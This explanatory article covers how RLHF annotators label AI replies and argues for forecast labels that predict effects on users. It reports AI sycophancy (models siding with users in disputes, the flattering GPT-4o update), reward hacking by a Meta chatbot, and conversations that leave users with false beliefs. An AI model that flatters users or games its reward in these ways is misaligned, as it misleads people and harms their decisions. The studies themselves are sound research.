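# Rating AI outputs by their predicted effects on users instead of by direct quality

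## What annotators are asked, and how the labels train a model

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but does not make it answer questions usefully. Annotators, usually paid contractors, then read the model's replies and mark which ones are better. Further training makes replies of the favoured kind more likely. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

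Annotators usually judge the reply itself. They can instead be asked to predict what the user will later feel and do because of the reply, and how other people will react. The choice of question matters when a reply reads well but serves the user badly. Often, though, the reply that looks better also has better effects, and annotators would choose it either way.

In an invented example, a woman with a steady office job wants to quit and sell home-baked dog treats by subscription. She shows an AI assistant her business plan and asks whether to resign. The plan is weak because she has no customers yet and her savings would last only four months. The assistant writes two replies, and the first praises her courage and tells her to go for it. The second points out that nothing in the plan shows anyone will pay, works out when her money would run out, and suggests that she keep her job while she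 tries to sign up twenty subscribers. The first reply is an example of sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. The kind of reply the assistant learns to write depends on which one the annotators choose, and their choice depends on what the developers asked them.

### From a choice between two replies to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. Finally, they trained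 the GPT-3 model further to write replies that score highly.

The annotator's task has changed little since. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Each annotator saw two replies, chose a point on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no neutral option, and wrote a rationale of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most closely.

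To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for reply A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the flattering reply 1.2 and the candid reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the predicted probability that an annotator picks the flattering reply is 69%. This probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result.

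Training then compares this probability with an annotator's actual choice. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reply she picked. If she picks the flattering reply, the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If she picks the candid one, the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a correction more than twice as strong. With many annotators judging this pair, the gap would settle where the predicted probability of each reply matches the share of annotators who chose it. A ranking of nine replies supplies 36 such pairs.

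A reward model never predicts the labels perfectly, partly because people disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labelers.

In the last stage the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, write the quantity to maximise as

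E[r(x, y)] − α · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the assistant in training and π_ref the model it started from. The first term is the average reward. KL measures how far the assistant's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and α sets how heavily drift counts against it. Neither formula contains anything about the question the annotators answered. If they had chosen the reply more likely to leave the user better off in six months, the same mathematics would produce a reward for that.

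The drift penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what developers want. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, explains that developers compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own taste into one number and then optimise hard against it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise for the measure itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Meta, where the researchers rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to earn a heart emoji. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts collected 28% more of them in a live test. But optimising too hard for that reward also produced a model that repeatedly signed off with "Bye! Sending Love!", an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers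 did not want.

### Four sources of signal

Suppose an annotator reads both replies to the dog-treat question and picks the candid one because it is accurate and clear. Her choice is a quality label, a direct judgement of the reply. She could instead give forecast labels, such as a 60% chance that the user resigns within a month of reading the flattering reply and a 20% chance after the candid one. The month is the labels' horizon, the time between the reply and the effect in question.

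The developers might also wait to see what happens. If the user did resign and closed the business in the autumn, that is an observed outcome. If someone rates the reply after learning this history, the rating is a hindsight label. The history can also be simulated, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this.

| Signal | Who supplies it | When | Cost | What the rater must know |
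|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality label | An annotator, an AI rater or the user | On reading the reply | From about a cent per comparison; far more for specialists | The subject, and what the user asked for |
| Forecast label | An annotator or an AI rater | On reading the reply | A quality label plus the time to think about the user | The user's circumstances, and how people in them tend to act |
| Hindsight label | An annotator, an AI rater or the user | After seeing real or simulated consequences | The rater's time plus a wait or a simulation | What followed, and what the user wanted |
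| Observed outcome | The user, through behaviour or a later survey | At the end of the horizon | Almost nothing for a logged click; a follow-up study for anything slower | Nothing, since nobody rates the reply |

Published prices for quality labels vary widely. In the human study for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned $0.01 per comparison, and three workers judged each item. Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a typical contract with a professional data vendor at around $500,000 and adds that buyers throw out much of the early batches. Language models can also do the rating, and Lambert and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which AI feedback cost a tenth as much as human feedback. According to his textbook, leading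 laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although synthetic data do comparably well in academic tests.

Observed outcomes are what forecast labels try to predict, but they can be scarce or slow to arrive. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and they warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to model. For the dog-treat business, the informative outcome arrives months after the developers want to train. An annotator can provide a forecast label the same afternoon, but its value depends on how well the annotator can guess.

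### The user and the annotator

Discussions of "human feedback" often do not distinguish between the user, who wrote the prompt and has to live with the reply, and a third party paid to read the exchange, though the two know different things. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had not written most of the prompts and so could misunderstand what a user meant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries, had respondents choose among replies to prompts they had not written, and notes that people might apply different criteria to replies they had asked for.

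One remedy is to have users rate the replies themselves. Users know what they wanted, but a user who scores a reply on reading it is still giving a quality label. She can also respond to surface appeal, which is whatever makes a reply look good when read, whether or not it helps later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies. Before the conversations, participants had said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Their ratings were at least as strongly associated with features nobody had asked them about, including length and formatting, as with text-based measures of those qualities. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so favoring length is not always a response to surface appeal. Still, the result suggests that users'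 own ratings are not necessarily considered judgments.

When a user reacts to a response with a heart emoji, the label is an outcome observed within seconds rather than an answer on a form. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on these hearts, so the model predicts the user's immediate reaction.

A human forecaster predicts, as an outsider, how a reply will affect the user. She is supposed to set her own taste aside, so she may find a flattering reply cloying and still correctly predict that the user will be delighted with it tonight. Forecast labels therefore don't automatically favour candour. If developers ask how the user will feel on finishing the reply, the flattering one will probably be rated higher, and the forecast will amount to an indirect quality rating. A candid reply has a chance if they ask how the user will feel about the advice in six months.

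### How much forecasting "helpful" already involves

Judging an output's quality can involve predicting its effects. In the instructions for their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. To judge whether a text will help with a task, labelers have to make some guess about what the user will do next. When two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers had to ask "which output is more likely to cause harm to an end user", which also requires a prediction.

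Other rating instructions also mix direct quality with predicted effects. In the helpfulness prompt that He and colleagues gave to AI raters, a reply counts as helpful if it draws out information that makes the user easier to help later in the conversation, so raters have to predict the next few turns. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asks raters whether a response has high quality "for achieving the user's goal". Liang and colleagues go further and argue that in many settings helpfulness depends on what happens after the user acts on the text and isn't a property of the text at all, so every evaluator who rates it before then is relying on foresight.

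Their argument seems right as a matter of definition, but the rationales in Wang and colleagues' data hint that annotators may do something different in practice. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first among the grounds for preferring a reply. Yet when the researchers searched the written reasons for keywords, about half contained words related to correctness and about half contained words related to coherence, while only 16.5% contained words such as "helpful" or "useful". A keyword count misses reasons put in other terms, and correctness is often why a reply helps. Still, the written reasons are mostly about the text itself. Annotators didn't record any forecast behind them, so the developers couldn't inspect or score it.

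A forecast label therefore differs from a quality label in degree and in explicitness. It names an effect and a time horizon, so it can later be checked against what the user went on to do. Quality labels have no such outside check. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which had 16 annotators choose between pairs of research reports, instead required candidates to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels before they could start, so that they would interpret the criteria in the same way.

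Early in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", which is close to asking for an explicit forecast. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs, especially since the prompts came from a testing page rather than finished products. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or contained violent content. This objection to forecasting is serious, but it applies most to prompts without context. It applies less to the woman with the dog treats, who has described her plan, her savings and the decision she faces.

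Quality labelling may also leave out questions like hers altogether. Wang and colleagues told annotators to flag any prompt seeking medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and flagged prompts received no rating. An annotator could reasonably have flagged her question, and then neither reply would have had a label.

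## When a reply people like is not the reply that helps them

Forecast labels are worth the extra effort only when the reply that reads best is not the one that helps most. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from recent studies of personal advice.

### Flattering replies and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the writer, but the models still endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post from someone who had hung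 their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that when a park has no bins, visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read one reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

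| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

If these participants had rated the replies for quality, they would have favoured the one that made them less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, about half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Participants trusted replies less when told an AI had written them, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

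The size of these effects depends on the comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict once, the sycophantic version neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. But a neutral baseline is imperfect too, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some participants in the live chat may also have been in the right and so had less to apologise for.

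The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An annotator can overlook this omission when she judges the reply as written, but to predict how the other person will react, she has to work out that person's view herself.

Despite these problems, chatbots don't necessarily give worse advice than people do. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies with 210 participants in which experts compared AI advice with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Training on approval has produced advice that experts often like too, so the problem lies in the cases where people approve of a reply because it agrees with them.

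### What users' ratings reward

Many chatbots let users rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to find out whether people approve of conversations that could harm them. They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might leave a user with false beliefs or in which the user handed the AI a moral judgement or a personal decision.

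Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health. In software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%.

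The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that users had gone against their own values by acting on the AI's words or moral judgments. Some had sent a message the AI wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

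Later ratings can correct some errors, but they can miss deception because a deceived user may stay satisfied. A forecast of how satisfied the user will be next month would miss it for the same reason. Predicting what the user will come to believe or do avoids this problem. Ratings are also imperfect evidence, because only some users leave one, each covers a whole conversation, and nobody rated an alternative reply. Some people may also want to hand over a decision and be content afterwards.

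Length had the strongest link with users' ratings in the PRISM data that Chen and colleagues analysed. Among replies to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 1-to-100 scale. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with a drop of 2.14. People also saw longer replies as more factual. These are associations from late-2023 models, and PRISM did not follow participants afterwards, so nobody knows whether the extra length helped them. The preference for length may partly reflect considered taste, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight.

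Reward models do not necessarily inherit all of these tendencies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless text to pick the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. Selection by the reward model therefore did not favour such replies, as raw user ratings might have, but it did little to reduce them.

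On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after release.

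This episode is often cited as a reason to judge replies by their longer-term effects, and OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the testers noticed the problem without waiting to see whether it harmed users over time. Careful quality labels might have caught it too, if OpenAI had given them more weight than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Effects over several weeks

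A poor reply does damage mainly when people act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do in a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, whose instructions varied how safety-minded, actionable and personalised its advice was. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

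*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This selectiveness offers limited protection, because a fluent chatbot can write a plausible justification for either side of a moral question.

Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. This is limited evidence that the replies people like differ from the replies that help them, because one short conversation is unlikely to shift a general measure of well-being, and no gain is different from harm. Luettgau and colleagues also screened every message and found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of them. The trial is relevant here mainly because it shows that many users act on what they read, even when the problem is serious, so an error in a reply can lead them to make a mistake in their own lives.

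To look for effects that build up, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. They had the chatbot users discuss personal topics every other day for three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than users of the other two. They also rated the conversation as more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice.

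By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with others. The most likely explanation in the data is that their standard of comparison changed. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

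The harm is real but small, and it is hard to forecast. A difference of a fifth of a point shows up only across hundreds of people after many conversations. No single reply caused it, and an annotator reading one reply has no realistic chance of predicting it. Forecast labels suit effects that can be traced to a particular piece of advice, such as a resignation or an angry message. Developers need trials like this one to detect gradual changes.

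Results from the same project suggest a simpler remedy for part of the problem. In an experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and boosting self-esteem, but no better for information and practical advice. Asking raters separately about the usefulness of the advice could therefore remove some of flattery's advantage without requiring anyone to predict effects. A general question about helpfulness would not, since people in the three-week trial rated the flattering conversations as more helpful. Not everyone wants flattery, either. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and the rest preferred the neutral or challenging one.

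### The argument over longer horizons

Two position papers from 2026 argue that AI developers rely too heavily on immediate approval. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that companies seldom follow up on outcomes that take time to appear, such as regret or progress towards a goal, and instead train models on choices between single replies. Standard evaluations miss the problem because they also mostly compare single replies.

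One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant suggests that the other person is probably busy. This is reasonable to say once, and an annotator might well prefer it. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from admitting that the other person is not interested, but an annotator rating a single reply would not mark it down for that.

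Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode, trained and tested for long-term well-being, that users can choose. They compare it to a mentor, whose advice is valuable partly because she is willing to say unwelcome things. They would keep the ordinary assistant for everything else.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on thinking, relationships, emotional life and identity, and in each area they set an immediate benefit against a possible later harm. A chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term but make human company feel like harder work over time. It can also speed up a professional's work while her skills fade, as in a year-long study of cancer specialists that they cite. Quality labels don't capture this loss of skill, since no user would mark down a fast, correct answer for making her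 slightly less expert. Much of the evidence is preliminary, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one of several causes.

They also take a warning from recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos for social media. Platforms found that clicks were a poor guide to what users valued and turned to longer-term measures, usually whether people kept coming back. But people return to things they use compulsively as well as to things that are good for them. A forecast question can repeat this mistake, because predicting a longer-term outcome helps only if that outcome is worth having. If annotators had predicted which users would return to the chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, correct predictions would have favoured the flattering chatbot.

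The opposing view is that immediate preference is the right default for most uses. Anderson and colleagues set out the case themselves: preference training has produced assistants that are broadly usable and do what most people want, while an assistant with views on the user's long-term good could become intrusive and drive people away. What a user wants now is also comparatively easy to learn, whereas the effect of a reply in six months is a guess. Even measuring that effect afterwards is hard, as Denton and colleagues concede, because so much else happens in a person's life. Rating replies by their predicted effects is also open to the charge of paternalism, which matters most when the forecast is used as a reward.

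Figures on real use support this default. Software development, the largest category of Claude conversations, had very little disempowerment potential, and even among conversations about relationships, more than nine in ten raised no moderate or severe concern. Anderson and colleagues agree that immediate preference is a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and looking things up, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The evidence justifies a different kind of label for some personal advice, but it gives little reason to use forecasts everywhere.

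### Sorting tasks

Three questions help to identify the tasks where a forecast is worth paying for.

- Can someone judge success on reading the reply? If so, a quality label will usually do.
- Does the user act on the reply? If she reads it and moves on, there is less to predict and less at stake.
- Does the harm come late? If it appears quickly, developers can often record what happened and need not pay anyone to guess.

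Forecasts have the strongest case when the answers are no, yes and yes.

| Task | Can success be judged on reading? | Does the user act on it? | Does the harm come late? | Most useful label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Mostly, with the help of tests | Yes | Usually not | Quality label and test results |
| Summarising | Yes, with the original at hand | Sometimes | Seldom | Quality label |
| Shopping advice | In part | Yes | After days or weeks | Observed outcome, or a short-horizon forecast |
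| Relationship advice | Seldom | Often | After weeks or months | Forecast label |

Predicting effects on users adds little when rating code, because a program that fails usually does so when somebody runs it. A security flaw can stay hidden for a year, but an experienced reviewer is more likely to find it by reading the code than by predicting what will happen to the user. Forecasts are more useful when a student asks for a finished program. The code may be perfect and she may still learn nothing, so a forecast of whether she could solve the next exercise alone would add information that no test of the program can provide.

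A user often wants a summary because she has not read the original, so she cannot tell what is missing. An annotator with both texts can check, and should usually spend the time reading the original properly rather than predicting how the summary will affect her. But if the document is a lease she is about to sign, an omission could cost her money months later, and the annotator can reasonably ask what she will wrongly believe after reading the summary.

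An annotator rating shopping advice can immediately check a recommended laptop's price and specifications, but not whether it will suit the buyer. A confident recommendation may please the buyer until the laptop arrives. Liang and colleagues chose online shopping for their experiment with simulated consequences largely for this reason. But buyers find out soon and returns are recorded, so a shop that runs its own assistant can observe the outcomes. A developer without those records could ask for a forecast covering the next few weeks, such as whether the buyer will keep the laptop.

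Relationship advice meets all three conditions. Suppose a man asks whether to send his brother a long message about an old grievance. The draft may be eloquent and the assistant's encouragement may feel supportive, but whether the advice helps depends on how the brother reacts to the message. If the brothers stop speaking, the developer will probably never find out. An annotator can at least consider how the brother is likely to respond.

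Topic alone is too coarse a filter, since a request to correct the spelling in a birthday card also concerns a relationship but needs no forecast. The user's situation matters too. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users showed signs of distress or dependence on the AI. Developers could do much of this sorting with a small language model. The same researchers used one as a first screen, and it kept almost 90% of the conversations that deserved a closer look. The woman with the dog-treat business would need a forecast, because she is about to act on the advice and her savings would take four months to run out.

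## Writing the forecast questions and collecting reasons

Developers must write forecast questions for each prompt that they decide needs a forecast, such as the dog-treat question. "How will the user react?" is too vague. One annotator might predict that the woman will be delighted tonight, another that she will quit her job, and a third that her family will worry. All three could be right, but because they predicted different outcomes, nobody could combine their answers or tell who forecast best.

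### What to ask, about whom and by when

Feelings, actions and other people's reactions need separate questions because a reply can have a good effect on one and a bad effect on another. The flattering reply will probably please the woman more, but it will also make her more likely to resign, and a single score for "effect on the user" would hide that difference. Actions are the easiest to check later, since she either resigned or did not. Feelings are harder to verify, but they can matter most when somebody writes to an assistant in grief. Other people's reactions matter most when the user is about to say or send something, like the man with the long message to his brother. When a reply might mislead, annotators should also predict what the user will believe.

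For personal advice, annotators should predict how this particular user will react, given what she has said about herself. When a prompt gives no such detail, they can only predict how people who send it typically react, which can hide the few users whose reactions matter most. For example, most people who ask how to skip lunch are busy, but a few have an eating disorder. For such prompts, developers can ask annotators what share of users would react badly.

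A forecast over a short horizon is easier to make and quicker to check, but a longer one gets closer to what the user cares about, though it leaves more room for chance events. The user's circumstances often suggest a suitable length. The woman's savings would last four months, so a forecast for next week would miss the damage, and one for five years would be mostly guesswork. One month is long enough to see whether she resigns, and six months is long enough to see whether the money runs out.

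A forecast also needs a comparison. A 60% chance of resigning hardly counts against the flattering reply if she would resign in 55% of cases anyway. If annotators forecast the same event for both replies, the difference between the two forecasts estimates the effect of choosing one reply over the other. Seeing the replies side by side helps annotators notice how they differ, but it can also make small differences seem larger than they would to the user, who will see only one. Developers who worry about this can have different people forecast each reply, but they will then need more annotators, because some people habitually guess high and others low.

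The last choice is the answer format. With free text, annotators can report an effect the designers never thought of, but someone has to sort the answers afterwards. A scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" is quick, though "likely" may mean 55% to one annotator and 90% to another. Probabilities avoid this and can be scored against what happens. If annotators give each of a hundred events a 60% chance, about sixty should happen. But probabilities look precise even when the annotator is guessing. A sensible form uses free text for the expected course of events, a probability for each event that someone could check, and a scale for feelings, which come in degrees.

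Whatever the format, annotators need a way to answer "I can't tell". Behavioural scientists have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion and interpret identical questions differently, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In the RLHF data they examined, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators in that data were giving their own judgements, and predictions of how an output will affect a stranger are unlikely to be more consistent.

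### Misinfo Reaction Frames

The closest precedent for forecast labels is *Misinfo Reaction Frames* (2021), in which Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues asked annotators how readers would respond to news headlines, many of them false. They argued that fact-checking alone does not show how a headline will affect its readers. For example, someone who mistrusts the government may share a conspiracy story even if they suspect it is untrue. The dataset records six things about each headline.

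| What the dataset records | Format | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer seems to imply | Free text | "some masks are better than others" |
| What readers would feel or think | Free text | "feeling angry" |
| What readers would do | Free text | "buy a mask" |
| How likely the article is to spread | Five-point scale | 4 |
| Whether the headline looks real | Real or misinformation | Real |
| Whether it is real | Fact-checkers' verdict | Misinformation |

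The dataset covers 25,164 headlines, nearly all about Covid-19 or climate change, with 674 about cancer. It contains 202,300 pairs of a headline and one annotation, such as a predicted action.

The annotators were Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and had at least 5,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 99% or more. The researchers then dropped anyone who told real headlines from false ones less than 70% of the time, which left 80 workers. This screening was sensible for judging what is true, but it's less clearly suited to forecasting, because people who are hard to fool do not necessarily know what will fool others. Gabriel and colleagues see the knowledgeable pool as a possible strength, because it shows which false headlines fool even well-informed readers. That holds for what the annotators believed, but not for their predictions about other people.

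Two annotators gave a headline the same real-or-false label 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Gabriel and colleagues report κ = .51, which by convention is moderate agreement and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of headlines. This κ covers only judgments of whether a headline looked real, so it does not measure whether annotators predicted the same reactions. The researchers also did not compare the predicted reactions with what real readers felt or did. They cite earlier evidence that what Mechanical Turk workers say they would share resembles what people share in practice, but that evidence is about predicting one's own behaviour.

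A forecast question can easily turn into a self-report, as one did on their form. Annotators judged whether readers would "typically have a reaction" to the news, and in the next question rated how likely they themselves were to read more about the article or share it. The dataset presents these ratings as the likelihood that an article will spread. The question also combined reading with sharing, although someone who opens a false story to check it does far less damage than someone who passes it on. On average, annotators gave 2.0 out of 5 to headlines they thought false and 3.2 to those they thought real. These ratings describe the habits of a careful group and may be a poor guide to what the public would do.

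Annotators had sometimes mixed up feelings and actions, so when the researchers cleaned the data, they moved single emotion words out of the action field and moved entries containing "want" into it. That was reasonable, but they also used rules to fill in missing feelings and actions. If annotators had thought a headline was false and said they were unlikely to share it, a program picked at random from phrases such as "feel lied to" and "feel suspicious". The dataset therefore contains some forecasts that nobody made, and it would have been better to leave those fields empty.

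Gabriel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5, language models of the time, to predict the annotations. On the five-point rating for spread, the best model reached an F1 score of about 31 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Always guessing the most common rating would have scored 11. The models picked up common patterns but missed the detail. For a headline about Covid and the American food supply, a human annotator predicted that readers would "want to know how their groceries will get to them", while GPT-2 produced "want to learn more". Both models are obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest. However, human annotators may also give bland answers like "want to learn more", which are usually correct but rarely useful.

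### Context, other groups and real comments

A remark can be harmless or hurtful depending on who makes it. "Your English is very good" may be a compliment from a language teacher to a student and an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes the situation, the speaker and the listener in every record, along with seven explanations: the speaker's intent, the group targeted, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the type of offence, and the listener's emotional and cognitive reactions. The emotional reaction covers short-term feelings, while the cognitive reaction covers what the listener learns, what she does next, and the longer-term harm of hearing such remarks repeatedly.

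On cases where context reverses the meaning of a remark, a model's accuracy fell 29% when the context was left out. For advice, the equivalent of including context is to copy the user's circumstances into the record before anyone forecasts. Zhou and colleagues also filled in their forms cheaply by having GPT-3.5 write about 32,000 records. Three people checked each of 567 explanations, and at least two of the three judged 97% of them likely. However, they were judging only whether a reaction was plausible, and a plausible reaction may never happen.

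*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *vicarious offence* for offence that one group expects another to take. About 20 annotators read each of 2,310 political comments from YouTube. They said how offensive they found the comment and then how offensive people with other political affiliations would find it. Because Democrats, Republicans and Independents all answered for themselves, the researchers could check the predictions about each group against that group's own answers. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other most about what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted it well, so high agreement among forecasters doesn't prove that they are accurate. Asking annotators for their own opinion in a separate field may still be useful, because it may make them less inclined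 to include that opinion in the forecast.

*That's so cute!* (Dwivedi-Yu and Halevy, 2022) uses no forecasts. Its method, CARE, takes readers' reactions from the comments under Reddit posts. A program searches the comments for phrases such as "this is so funny" and labels a post only when at least five comments express the same response. This produced labels for 230,000 posts, covering seven responses, including amusement and fear. When three people checked each post in a sample, at least two of them confirmed one or more of the labels for 94% of posts. But the checkers could read some of the comments, so this mainly shows that the program identified the reactions in the comments correctly.

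CARE's labels are observed outcomes, at least for the readers who chose to comment. A private conversation with an assistant has no commenters. Developers could look for similar phrases in the user's next message, but they would learn only how the user felt right after reading the assistant's reply.

### A completed form

The table shows an invented record for the dog-treat question, filled in by one annotator. She works from top to bottom, so she writes what she expects to happen before she gives any numbers, and gives her own opinion last.

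| Field | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| User's situation | Steady office job, no customers yet, savings for four months; asks whether to resign | The same |
| What the reply gives her | Praise and encouragement, no new information | The date her money would run out, and a target of twenty subscribers |
| Rationale | "She already has a plan and wants permission. This removes her last doubt. If she resigns, then in about 7 cases out of 10 sales won't cover her bills and her savings will run out." | "She'll be disappointed, but she can test the idea while she is still being paid. Some people would quit anyway. If she does, she'll be better prepared, so I'd say 6 cases out of 10." |
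| Feeling on finishing the reply (1 = very bad, 7 = very good) | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that she resigns within one month | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that her savings run out within six months | 42% | 12% |
| Chance that someone close to her objects to her decision within one month | 50% | 20% |
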